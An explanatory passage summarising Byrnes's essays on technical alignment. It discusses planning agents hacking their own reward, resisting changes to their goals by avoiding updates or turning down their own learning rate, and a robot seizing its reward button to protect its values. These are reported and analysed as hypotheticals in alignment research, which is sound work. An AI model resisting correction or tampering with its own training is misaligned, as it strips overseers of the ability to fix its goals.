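Byrnes's essay *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, describes a dilemma for anyone who trains a planning agent. If the agent's value estimates become perfectly accurate, the agent will rate a plan to hack its own reward very highly, because the plan would bring a huge reward. If the estimates stay inaccurate, the agent wants something other than what the reward function rewards. Byrnes concludes that an update should be judged by whether it brings the agent's desires closer to what its designers intended, rather than by whether it makes the estimates more accurate.

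Engineers could stop updating the agent's desires before those desires fit the reward function too closely. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes points out that the agent might do this itself. It could avoid situations that would change what it wants, much as people avoid cigarettes so as not to become addicted, or it could hack into its own software and turn down the learning rate.

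An agent with plans for the distant future would often have good reason to refuse a change to its goals, whether the change comes from a reward button or from an engineer, because its plans would then fail. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, and he refuses because the campaign would then fail. Quintin Pope, quoted by Turner, makes the related point that the tidying robot might seize the button after all, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

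An agent's resistance to changes in its goals is useful if those goals are what the designers wanted, because it protects them from a faulty reward. Otherwise, it prevents the designers from correcting the goals.

Byrnes calls this resistance a very strong default, but not inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want because they see them as growing wiser, though perhaps only because they have no choice. An agent could also have other wishes that lead it to accept correction. It can't have such wishes at the start of training, when its values are random, so the designers have to rely on it being too incompetent to interfere. Later they have to rely on it endorsing the process that changes its goals. Byrnes doubts that anyone could make interference impossible for a highly intelligent agent, so the agent would have to start accepting correction before it became able to interfere.
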